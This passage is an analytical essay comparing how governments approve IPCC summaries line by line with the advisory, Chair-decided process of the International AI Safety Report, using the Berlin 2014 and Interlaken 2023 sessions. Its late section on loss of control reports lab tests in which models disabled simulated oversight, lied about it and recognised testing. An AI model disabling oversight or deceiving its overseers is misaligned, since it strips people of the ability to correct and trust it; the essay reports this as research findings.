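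There are also options between letting governments only advise and requiring their consensus, as the IPCC does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the 2024 workshop, suggested one for the UN's panel in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). An Advisory Council could amend the text if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change, and it would approve the final report by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. A government that found a passage too gloomy could force a vote on it, which no country can do under the Report's rules, but it could not block the whole report on its own.

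## How governments approve an IPCC summary line by line

Because the IPCC works by consensus, a government that dislikes a sentence in a summary can keep objecting until the others change or remove it. This power covers much less of each IPCC report than people often assume.

### What governments approve and what they only accept

Governments approve only the summaries of IPCC reports, although many accounts say they approve the reports themselves. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates went line by line through the 33-page summary of Working Group III's volume on limiting climate change. According to the magazine Third World Resurgence, they did not negotiate the 100-page technical summary or the 16 underlying chapters, which ran to over a thousand pages. They approved about 3% of the volume and only accepted the rest, and the cover has to carry a notice making this clear.

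Even this article says that governments "adopted" the summary, which in IPCC terms is a different procedure.

| Text | Endorsement | Who gives it | How closely they go through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group summary | Approval | Working Group | Line by line |
| Working Group chapters and technical summary | Acceptance | Working Group | As a whole |
| Synthesis Report summary | Approval | Whole IPCC | Line by line |
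| Longer part of the Synthesis Report | Adoption | Whole IPCC | About a page at a time |
| Overview chapter of guidelines for counting emissions | Adoption | Whole IPCC | Section by section |

The whole IPCC must also accept a Working Group's summary, but this is close to a formality. Under the IPCC's procedures, the later plenary cannot change the approved text, because all governments may attend the Working Group's session. The plenary notes any substantial disagreements and accepts the summary.

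For the Synthesis Report, governments provisionally approve the summary first. They then go through the longer part and note where the authors must change it to match the summary or the earlier reports. Once the authors have made these changes, the plenary adopts the longer part and gives the summary final approval. Adoption seems to get much less attention than approval of the summary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a reporting service that observes IPCC sessions, gave about 17 pages of its record of the March 2023 session to the summary and less than one to the longer part.

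A summary can also affect the chapters of a Working Group volume. If the approved wording no longer matches a chapter, the authors correct the chapter and, according to an IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024, list the changes in writing. When governments cut a finding from the summary, this does not usually create a mismatch, so the chapters can keep the finding.

### A week in plenary

After governments send their last written comments on a summary, the authors have about two weeks to revise it, and they do much of this at the venue in the last few days before the session. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book that draws on interviews and observation of sessions, notes that governments often receive the revised draft only a day or even an hour before the session starts. The co-chairs time its release carefully, because delegates who get it early can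 build a stronger case against it, while those who get it late may begin by complaining that they have not had time to read it.

Staff project the draft onto a screen and highlight the current section in yellow. The section's authors sit on the podium with the co-chair, explain their latest changes and point to the evidence in the chapters. Delegates ask what terms mean, object or suggest new wording, and the co-chair presses them to be brief and concrete. The authors then say whether a suggestion fits the chapter. Once nobody objects, the delegates move on to the next sentence.

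If delegates cannot agree in the plenary, the co-chair moves the discussion to a smaller group. This may be a contact group, which meets at a scheduled time and generally has two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It may also be a huddle, which is less formal, is led by a Bureau member, and may gather at the side of the hall or in a corridor. In both, delegates question the authors directly, and the authors may step outside to redraft or consult colleagues from their chapter. On the hardest points, delegates send a photo of the new wording to their government or phone a minister. The agreed text then goes back to the plenary, where any government can still object.

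A small dispute in Berlin shows how the authors' check works. *Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III* (Gutiérrez, Kosolapova and colleagues, 2014), the Bulletin's record of that meeting, describes a US proposal to say that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. An author replied that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree, and that the percentage would depend on the period and on the method of converting the gases to a common scale. After informal talks, the plenary agreed to say that about 25% of emissions had been in the form of other gases "annually, since 1970", which kept the US point but left out the cumulative claim that the literature did not support.

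Progress is often slow at first because delegates need little technical knowledge to have an opinion on an introduction. Three or four sentences can take hours, and the meeting may still be on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day. In Berlin the co-chairs displayed a meter that compared progress through the text with time used. Experienced chairs let delegates talk early on to earn their trust, and later use the shortage of time to push for agreement. Most sessions end with at least one night of work.

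A fairly small group of governments does most of the talking. *The Politics of Approval* counts how often the Bulletin mentioned each government in its summaries of the three Working Group sessions of 2021 and 2022. About 30 governments took part regularly, and the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made 59% of the interventions. Most countries that have attended approval sessions for Synthesis Reports sent one delegate on average, and one person cannot be in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. The counts do not measure influence, but they show that some small countries spoke often. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions, twice China's share.

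### What authors can refuse

Under the IPCC's procedures, the summary must be consistent with the full report, and Coordinating Lead Authors "should be consulted" to ensure that it is. In practice, the authors judge whether a change fits the chapters, and a government that wants an unsupported statement has to get them to accept it. Defenders of approval often say that scientists keep a veto over inaccuracy, though the procedures do not use the word "veto".

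The authors can reject a statement as false, but not a deletion, because a summary can leave out an important finding and still be accurate. They can argue that the deletion would mislead readers, and some have threatened to resign or to publish what governments removed. But they also want the session to end with an approved summary, which weakens these threats.

Governments get their leverage from the need for consensus and the lack of time. Principles that the IPCC agreed in the early 1990s require them to make their best efforts to reach consensus. If they fail, they must explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. A session has only four or five days for the whole text, and one delegation can use up much of that time by objecting repeatedly. It can also reopen sentences that others thought were settled. *The Politics of Approval* describes another tactic, in which a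 delegation stays away from a huddle and then rejects the result because it was not there, although this complaint may be genuine when the delegation has only one member.

A government that holds out alone also risks being singled out. At a 1995 session in Madrid, Saudi Arabia objected to text that a contact group had already agreed. Ben Santer, the lead author, lost his temper, and the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban told him that his job was to serve governments, not to have independent opinions. Saudi Arabia ended up isolated and withdrew its objection rather than be the only country named in a footnote. Holding out is much easier with allies, as the Berlin session showed.

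### Berlin, 2014: countries grouped by income

The draft 2014 summary used four World Bank income groups to show how emissions differed between richer and poorer countries: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. In the contact group, the authors argued that researchers widely used income and that, of all the indicators they had assessed, it was the most important determinant of a country's emissions. They also said four was the best number of groups because it kept the countries within each group similar and the groups distinct (Gutiérrez and colleagues).

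Three participants told the Associated Press (2014) anonymously that some developing countries wanted only two categories, developed and developing, as in the UN climate talks. Others suggested regions or measures of human development. The objectors said that the World Bank's categories were not relevant to climate change, and that sorting countries by income at one point in time would bias the results. They also complained that income did not "capture history", meaning rich countries' past emissions.

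The categories mattered because governments were negotiating a new climate agreement, and the objectors expected negotiators to use the summary. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier agreement, developed countries had taken the lead on cutting emissions. A simple division between developed and developing countries kept fast-growing economies in the same group as the poorest ones, while the income groups separated them. The authors pointed out that the simple division would also hide how low emissions still were in the poorest countries.

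The contact group met over three days. Some countries suggested a footnote saying that the categories had no meaning outside the IPCC, but others thought this was not enough. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to use four groups nearly the same as before. Several countries rejected that too. On Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, told the plenary that there was no consensus and proposed deleting the figures. The plenary agreed, although Austria, Madagascar, Mexico, Saint Lucia, the UK, the United States and others expressed concern.

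Four figures were removed. Three used the income groups, and the fourth showed carbon dioxide emissions by region. The group could not agree on replacement text either, so it also cut two paragraphs and part of a third, which covered differences in emissions growth and in emissions per person. One country asked that the summary at least refer readers to the chapters behind the missing text. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others opposed this. The plenary also removed two chapter references, so readers of the summary would not learn from it that the analysis existed.

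The income groups were deleted only from the summary and stayed in the chapters, although *The Politics of Approval* says in one place that the material disappeared from "the final report". When governments accepted the chapters on 12 April, Saudi Arabia and several others declared "substantial disagreement" with the groups. Raman (2014), in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*, lists twelve countries that registered reservations or conditions, including India, Egypt and Malaysia. Their objections did not change the chapters, and authors later published the deleted figures in *Science*.

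Bolivia, one of the twelve, acknowledged that the scientific literature accepted grouping by income but said it was inappropriate for policymaking. The authors in Berlin had a well-established method and agreed on how to use it, so the dispute is some evidence against the idea that line-by-line approval fails mainly where scientific agreement is weak. The objectors were right, though, that how to group countries is partly a matter of judgement and that the choice could affect the negotiations. Under the Report's rules, a member of the advisory panel could have made the same arguments and Bengio could have printed the figures anyway.

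### Interlaken, 2023: the Synthesis Report

The session that approved the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report met in Interlaken, Switzerland, from 13 to 19 March 2023. The procedures envisage a summary of 5 to 10 pages, but this one had 36, according to the Third World Network. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*, an article that draws on the Bulletin's record, describes several disputes:

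- Finland wanted the summary to identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the statement stayed out.
- China opposed a footnote on the cuts needed by 2035 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which were 60% for greenhouse gases as a whole and 65% for carbon dioxide. It accepted the figures in a table.
- Germany wanted one paragraph to put less emphasis on carbon capture and storage, which removes carbon dioxide at the source of pollution, and to mention its limits. Saudi Arabia replied that any extra context should include the benefits. The limits ended up in a footnote.
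- India, Bolivia and China wanted to mention the transfer of technology from rich to poor countries. The United States opposed this, and the summary left it out.

EcoWatch concludes that major emitters and fossil fuel producers weakened the summary. That is partly true, since readers are less likely to notice a figure in a table or a warning in a footnote. But Finland, Germany and the group led by India were asking for changes to the scientists' text, so a government that blocked those changes did not necessarily weaken it. Consensus can stop governments from strengthening a text as well as from weakening it. The IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, also found that no single delegation had dominated the discussions.

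The Synthesis Report drew its evidence from six earlier reports, according to the IPCC, three from the Working Groups and three on special topics. Governments had already accepted these reports, so the session could not alter them, including anything they contained on fossil fuels or technology transfer. But governments could ask the authors to change the longer part of the Synthesis Report to match the summary in "tone and content". A compromise on the summary could therefore lead to changes in the longer part more easily than in the chapters of a Working Group volume.

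The meeting also overran its scheduled end on Friday 17 March. That evening, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, delegates planned to work until 2 am and start again at 6 am if much remained. They finished on Sunday, by which time most delegates from developing countries had left. On leaving, Brazil's delegate pointed out that nobody from South America would be in the room and that everyone from Africa had already gone. The remaining delegates informally agreed not to change the text unless they had to, out of fairness to those who had left.

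By the Sunday, consensus meant only that nobody still in the room objected. This is a serious weakness in a process whose main advantage over the Report's is that every government can take part.

### Whether approval weakens the findings

One of the best-known charges of political dilution came from Robert Stavins, an economist at the Berlin session who had helped write the section on international cooperation. Afterwards, he sent the Bureau a letter of complaint and published the text that governments had deleted. He wrote that, in small groups behind closed doors, government representatives "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". In *Understanding the IPCC*, a later article in Resources, he complained that some of the press had exaggerated his criticism, which was about how approval had affected that one section, not about the IPCC process as a whole.

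*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) examined a much larger sample, using text analysis to compare drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments, as Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* explains. The summaries grew by 17% to 53% on average during revision, according to figures from the study cited in *The Politics of Approval*.

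A 2016 conference abstract, *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*, apparently describes another part of the same research, in which the team examined every revision to one summary they knew well. Most changes came before the approval session and mainly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes at the session focused more on policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and the finer points of expert judgement. On this evidence, governments at the session mostly adjust the emphasis of a text that authors have already revised heavily.

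The researchers had worked within the IPCC themselves. Chris Field, one of the team, had co-chaired Working Group II for the 2014 assessment, and he called the approval process "a little jewel". Katharine Mach told Carnegie Science that agreeing on every sentence gives scientists and governments ownership of the science. Their experience helped them interpret the changes, but it gave them some reason to defend the process.

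Counting the revisions between drafts shows little about their importance. The Berlin deletions probably mattered more than dozens of small wording changes. Comparing drafts also cannot reveal what authors left out because they expected governments to object. *The Politics of Approval* finds that authors choose their key messages carefully with the approval session in mind, so some dilution may happen before there is a draft to compare.

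Its account of the sessions is less favourable than Mach and colleagues', though the two agree on a good deal. Most government interventions replace words or reorder sentences. Some make difficult science clearer, and others make it harder to follow. At the 2022 session of Working Group III, the Bulletin recorded seven attempts by Saudi Arabia to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions, which would limit those sentences to emissions that are not captured. That session's summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments wanted to make it less useful.

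The record by Gutiérrez and colleagues makes it easier to compare the wording before and after. A draft sentence in Berlin attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and others wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". The final version attributed about 78% of the growth from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and added that the share from 2000 to 2010 was similar. It is longer than the draft but at least as informative.

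Other sentences became vaguer. The draft said that more than half of carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, had occurred in the last 40 years. China questioned how the authors could have high confidence in this when some of the underlying figures were so uncertain. The final version says "about half" and leaves out the tonnages. A sentence on ending fossil fuel subsidies lost the word "significant" before "reductions", and governments dropped a footnote with the projected figures. The authors supported dropping the footnote, partly because the projected reductions were not very large.

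None of these changes made a sentence false, so the authors' veto seems to have worked. It may be less reliable for statements of confidence, which depend more on judgement. At a Working Group II session in 2007, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though accounts of the incident differ.

Approval changes most findings only a little and clarifies some of them, so the evidence doesn't support the criticism that it weakens the summary as a whole. But it can remove findings that affect what governments will have to do. Material cut from the summary remains in the chapters, but *The Politics of Approval* reports one author as saying that hardly anyone reads a whole chapter except reviewers, other researchers and students.

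## Advice, recorded dissent and government backing

Governments have no session at which they could cut a finding from the International AI Safety Report. They can only advise, through the people they nominate. An adviser who fails to persuade Bengio may have their objection printed in the report.

### How the Chair settles disputes

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, Bengio and the Secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus on the content (paragraph 31). If the panel's meetings do not produce one, Bengio decides (paragraph 32). Members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix (paragraph 33).

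Both bodies therefore aim for consensus. An IPCC plenary usually changes or removes a sentence if it can't reach consensus on it. If the Report's panel can't agree, Bengio decides and can leave the sentence as it was, so members gain little by holding out and can't cause a deadlock.

Paragraph 33 does not specify who decides the note's wording, how long it may be or whether the writers may reply. It covers only panel members, so a senior adviser such as Arvind Narayanan has no equivalent right to put a disagreement on record.

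When governments cannot agree, the IPCC also records differing views on request. It puts disagreements about the science in the relevant document and those about policy or procedure in the record of the session. The Bureau's footnotes to Technical Papers are the closest match to what Bengio can offer a panel member.

IPCC governments seldom want a footnote, because they can press for a change to the text instead. Saudi Arabia gave way in Madrid in 1995 to avoid being the only country named in one. An unsuccessful objector on the Report's panel can get at most a footnote.

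### The dissents on record

The UK government's interim edition of May 2024 has a short section called "Differing views", placed after the Chair's closing note. Both of its entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who worked for Ireland's public research funder.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text did not treat the future of AI as predetermined. But he thought the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that this might weaken the Report's effect on policymakers.

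His second entry asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and that they discuss regulation as well as technical remedies. He also asked them to cover human rights assessments carried out before companies develop and deploy AI systems, and called the lack of this coverage "a significant omission".

Neither entry disputes a scientific finding, and nothing was recorded for the other 31 members. This is surprising, because some lines in the text are contestable. The conclusion, for example, states that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. Governments have argued for decades about this principle, which holds, roughly, that uncertainty is not a good reason to put off action against serious harm. The sentence also comes close to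 making a recommendation, which the rules forbid. Somebody would probably have objected to it in a line-by-line session.

Seoighe's notes had mixed results. The UK government's 2025 edition stated near the start that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". The equivalent page of the interim edition had no statement as positive as this. The change may have been a response to his complaint, although other readers could easily have asked for the same thing.

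He had less success on human rights. The 2025 edition had no chapter on the subject, and in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues listed it among the broader concerns they were leaving to other assessments. Seoighe could advise on the scope, but Bengio decided it. An IPCC member in Ireland's position could have pressed the point again when the plenary settled the outline of the next report.

Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its contents:

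| Edition | Countries with a nominee | US nominee | Section for differing views | Ministers' forewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 30 | Yes | Two entries, both from Ireland's nominee | UK, South Korea |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 30 | Yes | None | UK, France |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | 29 | No | None | UK, India |

A member's objection could still be in a footnote, since the rules allow either place, but a reader would have to come across it.

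The lack of a section does not show that the panel agreed. In the 2025 edition, the contributing experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They counted the panel among those experts, so some nominees may well have disagreed with parts of the text without asking for a note. A member who disagreed might have thought the text presented both sides fairly, or have won enough changes to be satisfied. An official might have needed a minister's permission to put the country's name beside an objection.

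The members may not have had the chance to record a dissent in the 2026 edition, because paragraph 33, like the paragraphs on the Chair's powers, applied only to the first two publications. The writers probably followed it anyway, but if the right to dissent had lapsed, the absence of dissents is weaker evidence that the members agreed.

### What "backed by" commits a government to

The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the 2026 edition as "backed by" the panel that governments and international bodies had nominated. Some journalists shortened this to say that the countries and organisations themselves backed the report. That overstates what the governments agreed to, because the rules include no step at which a government accepts the findings.

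Even the longer version implies more support than the procedure establishes, because the panel does not vote on the finished text and the rules do not call for its members to endorse it. Members comment, see a near-final version and may record a dissent. "Backed" could mean that they all supported the result or only that none of them left the panel.

The disclaimer limits the commitment further, because it mentions governments only as supporters of the Report's development and does not claim that they share its views. A government could therefore help produce the Report and reject its conclusions without contradicting itself.

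The description of the panel also became more guarded during 2025. In January, the first full edition printed the members' names under a statement that their governments had nominated them. The UK government's First Key Update, in October, described the panel as giving "technical feedback only" and said that neither the panel nor the Report endorsed any policy or regulatory approach. It omitted the members' names, which were listed on a website instead. The second Key Update and the 2026 edition did the same. Perhaps a government had asked for more distance, or the writers just wanted to prevent misunderstandings.

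Four governments have gone further by having a minister write or sign a foreword. The UK has done so in every edition, and South Korea, France and India each did so in the edition prepared for the summit they hosted. In the 2025 edition, the British and French ministers jointly called the Report a "landmark". A year later, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risks were "still immature", with significant gaps in the evidence. This is the closest a government has come to endorsing one of the Report's findings in the Report itself.

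But a minister's foreword does not mean that officials have reviewed the text. Vaishnaw listed the concentration of power among the challenges the 2026 edition reviews, although it has no chapter on the subject. An IPCC delegation that had spent a week on the summary would be less likely to make such a mistake.

### The United States in 2026

Saif Khan of the Commerce Department first represented the United States on the panel. He appears in both the interim edition and the first full edition, which came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. By July 2025, the UK government listed Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, in his place, so the new administration had probably replaced the nominee rather than given up the seat.

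The UK government's second Key Update still referred to representatives from 30 countries on 25 November 2025. The edition of 3 February 2026 names 29, without the United States. If the November figure was up to date, the United States left in the ten weeks between. It could have left earlier if the figure was copied from October without being checked.

Bengio confirmed the decision when the 2026 edition came out, saying that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The 2024 rules do not mention signing, so he may have meant that the United States refused to be listed among the nominating countries. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the US government seems not to have explained the decision publicly.

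Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later led the American delegation to the 2026 Delhi summit. In his speech there, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled how Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented Kratsios's speech as a rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

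Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the US administration opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks. But a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some issues, and talks with allies were continuing.

A general retreat from international bodies is therefore the more likely explanation. The White House had also announced in January that it intended to leave the IPCC, whose rules are very different. But the Report does not govern anything or recommend policies, so opposition to global governance is not an obvious reason to reject it. American officials also commented on the drafts, so they may have disliked something in the text.

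At an IPCC session, an American delegate who wanted to change the summary would have had to object to particular sentences in front of other governments and the authors, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin would probably have recorded the main disputes. With allies or enough persistence, the United States might have got some of those sentences weakened or deleted. The summary would then have been worse in places, but readers would have known who wanted the changes.

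The United States had no way to delay the Report's publication, and the edition came out in time for the Delhi summit. This is the clearest practical benefit of having governments advise on the text instead of approving it. A government could withdraw its name late in the process, but it could not remove any findings.

A drawback of this arrangement is that nobody outside the process knows what the Americans asked for or whether the writers changed anything in response. If the writers softened a passage to keep the United States involved, they lost its backing anyway. Readers would have learned more from a note under paragraph 33 than from a missing name, but a note would not have helped a government that did not want to be associated with the Report at all.

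A powerful country can still gain some influence by leaving, even if its departure cannot stop publication. Losing a small country would hardly affect the Report's reputation, but losing the United States removes the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Bengio has said that wider international agreement on the evidence would be better. A chair who thinks so may be tempted to accommodate the largest countries, even though the rules give every nominee the same standing. At the IPCC, any member can withhold consensus, so a small state has a formal power that does not depend on how much its departure would matter.

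### The ownership argument

The main argument for letting governments approve an assessment is that it makes them feel the result is partly theirs. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, make a version of this argument for a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. They argue that those who have to act on the findings should help produce them, as IPCC governments do from the outline to the summary.

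When the assessment is connected to international negotiations, governments can be held to evidence they have already approved. A delegate who disputes a finding in climate talks can be asked why their government agreed to it at the IPCC. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this connection also brings politics into the assessment, and they see rules on policy neutrality, conflicts of interest and errors as ways to manage it.

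Their strongest evidence is about how the IPCC works internally. Hannah Hughes has studied it since 2008 and watched two of the approval sessions in 2022. For this paper, the team invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part. People with this experience can explain well how governments come to feel responsible for a summary, but are less able to show what those governments would have done with a summary they had only advised on.

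The IPCC's record does not fully support the claim, on which the argument partly rests, that a government cannot disown what it has approved. In Berlin in 2014, twelve countries recorded reservations or conditions while letting the report go through. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States declared that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings. That December, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to note it.

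American delegates also helped to negotiate the IPCC summaries of 2021 to 2023, and less than three years after the last of them the White House said the country would leave the panel. Approval therefore does not bind a later government, but it probably makes backing out more awkward. The four countries in Katowice had to explain why they would not welcome a report whose summary they had helped to approve. A government that rejects the AI Safety Report has no earlier approval to explain, and it can correctly point out that it was never described in the disclaimer as agreeing with the report.

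The argument also assumes that governments are more likely to use a text they have approved. The history of climate negotiations provides some support for this. According to Hughes and colleagues, the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, was the basis for negotiating the UN's climate convention of 1992. The countries that fought over income groups in Berlin are also unlikely to have done so if they had expected negotiators to ignore the summary.

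It is hard to tell how much of that use comes from approval. The IPCC has had a close relationship with UN climate negotiations almost from the beginning, and negotiators might have used its reports even if governments had only commented on them. Hughes and colleagues also find gaps in governments' uptake of the IPCC's findings, so line-by-line approval does not guarantee use.

There is little public evidence that governments have used the Report. Bengio presented the interim edition at the Seoul summit, and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised that the 2026 edition would be "showcased" in Delhi. The Office of the Chair expected that edition's findings to inform the discussions there. These efforts to reach an audience came mostly from the people who produced or commissioned the Report, and they do not show that a finding changed a government's decision.

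Before the Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but he thought such meetings could help countries coordinate informally. If the Report works in that way, its influence will be hard to document, because an official who reads it and asks a company better questions about safety testing may never cite it. The ownership argument is therefore hard to test on AI, since a lack of visible use could mean either that governments ignore the Report or that they use it without saying so.

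The UK has a competing theory of why governments use an assessment. According to Digital Watch, the UK said in its February 2026 statement on the UN Scientific Panel that trust in the panel was essential both for legitimacy and "for its reports to be widely utilised". On this view, a government uses a report because it trusts the scientists, and negotiating the wording could reduce that trust. This would favour the Report's procedures if governments trust a process run by one chair and a largely British Secretariat.

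Both theories are probably right about some governments. A ministry with its own AI specialists can judge the quality of the evidence and may prefer a text that diplomats haven't edited. A ministry without specialists may want to know that its representatives had a real say before it relies on other countries' experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tried to serve both kinds of government in its 2025 proposal for the UN's panel. The proposal paired an expert committee with a council of 40 member states, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy and policy impact. But around 150 UN members would have had no seat on the council, and the ownership argument gives no reason to think they would feel bound by what it approved.

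The argument also depends on what happens after approval. Hughes and colleagues want accountability built into the negotiations as well as the assessment. Climate diplomats have a treaty and annual conferences where they can hold one another to the text, while the governments behind the Report have a series of summits with changing hosts and themes. Even if these governments approved every line, they would have no regular negotiation where a government had to answer for ignoring the findings.

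## Scientific agreement and how each body reports it

Line-by-line approval produces agreement among governments, which can exist without agreement among scientists, and vice versa. In Berlin in 2014, the authors agreed that income was a sound way to group countries, but governments deleted the figures anyway. A year earlier, different methods gave different values for climate sensitivity (how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled), so the scientists could not agree on a best estimate. Governments still approved a summary with a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and a footnote explaining that there was too little agreement to give a best estimate.

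Governments can approve a sentence about how much scientists disagree, as long as the authors have a consistent way to express that disagreement. A lack of scientific agreement therefore does not by itself explain why no government approves the Report.

### The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language

Under the IPCC's procedures, authors should use "calibrated uncertainty language", a fixed vocabulary based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. The IPCC defined the terms in a 2010 guidance note, which has separate scales for confidence and likelihood.

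Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then consider both ratings together to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Findings with robust evidence and high agreement receive the highest levels, but there is no formula for the cases in between, and the levels are not probabilities.

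Likelihood terms do stand for probabilities. Authors can use them when statistics, models or their own expert judgement allow them to quantify a finding:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
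| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

For example, Working Group I's 2013 summary found it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of 95% or more, that people had caused more than half of the rise in average surface temperature between 1951 and 2010. The sentence has no confidence term because the guidance lets authors omit one when their confidence is high or very high. Readers who know this can infer that the evidence was strong too.

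Most readers do not know the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, members of the public tended to give its terms probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vocabulary is probably more useful to the people who write and approve a report. To use it, a chapter's authors must decide together how sure they are, and delegates then have something precise to challenge, as China did in Berlin when it questioned the high confidence in a finding about past emissions.

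The IPCC does not require its authors to be unanimous either. Lead Authors must record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain, the Review Editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

### Loss of control in three editions

The Report also has to state where experts disagree, but it has no fixed scale for doing so. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks, readers could not tell what probability they meant. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

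Loss of control is a good test of this approach because experts disagree strongly about it and all three editions cover it. The term refers to scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

The UK government's interim edition of May 2024 reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because they were not capable enough. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

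The writers also explained why the argument was hard to settle. There was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood or for predicting when AI would acquire the relevant capabilities. Some mathematical models suggested that many goal-seeking systems would resist being switched off, but most of these models assumed that a system's goal was chosen at random, whereas developers strongly influence the goals of real systems. The writers used expert opinion as a guide but warned that it "cannot replace" research.

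The UK government's edition of January 2025 described nearly the same split, but with the experts in the middle seeing a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of a low-likelihood one. Those experts may have become more worried, or the writers may only have changed the wording. On a scale like the IPCC's, the change would have had a definite meaning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the January 2025 passage and treats the range of opinion as a reason to develop better methods of risk assessment.

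By 2026 the writers had more experiments to report. Bengio and colleagues organised most of the chapter around three conditions for loss of control: a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models had recognised that they were being tested. But models still could not reliably complete important steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. The writers concluded that the evidence had grown but was not enough to determine whether such behaviour would lead to a real loss of control.

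The definition of "loss of control" also changed. The 2024 report covered society becoming unable to constrain AI, partly because people might hand over too many decisions to it. The 2026 chapter covers only cases in which a system actively undermines control, and leaves over-reliance on AI mostly to another chapter. An expert asked about "loss of control" in both years might therefore have been judging two different risks.

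"Some experts" is also vague. It could mean a handful of people or half the field, and the passages on the split of opinion give no numbers. The IPCC's vocabulary would not have provided a head count either, because its agreement rating applies mainly to the literature. Authors following the 2010 guidance would probably have called the evidence limited and the agreement low, which leads to low confidence, and they would normally not have given a likelihood. A hurried minister could easily have read "low confidence" as "low risk". Describing the camps at least makes clear that some well-informed people are very worried.

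Bommasani mentions the related criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes that authors can estimate numerically and may downplay extreme ones. In a well-known case, the IPCC projected in 2007 that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the literature gave no good basis for estimating them. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many people quoted only the range. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, so the same tendency could do even more damage in the Report.

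### Scenarios and forecasts

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific about the future of AI. They worked with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030:

- Progress stalls. AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human help.
- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant that can carry out limited errands online.
- Progress continues. AI can complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
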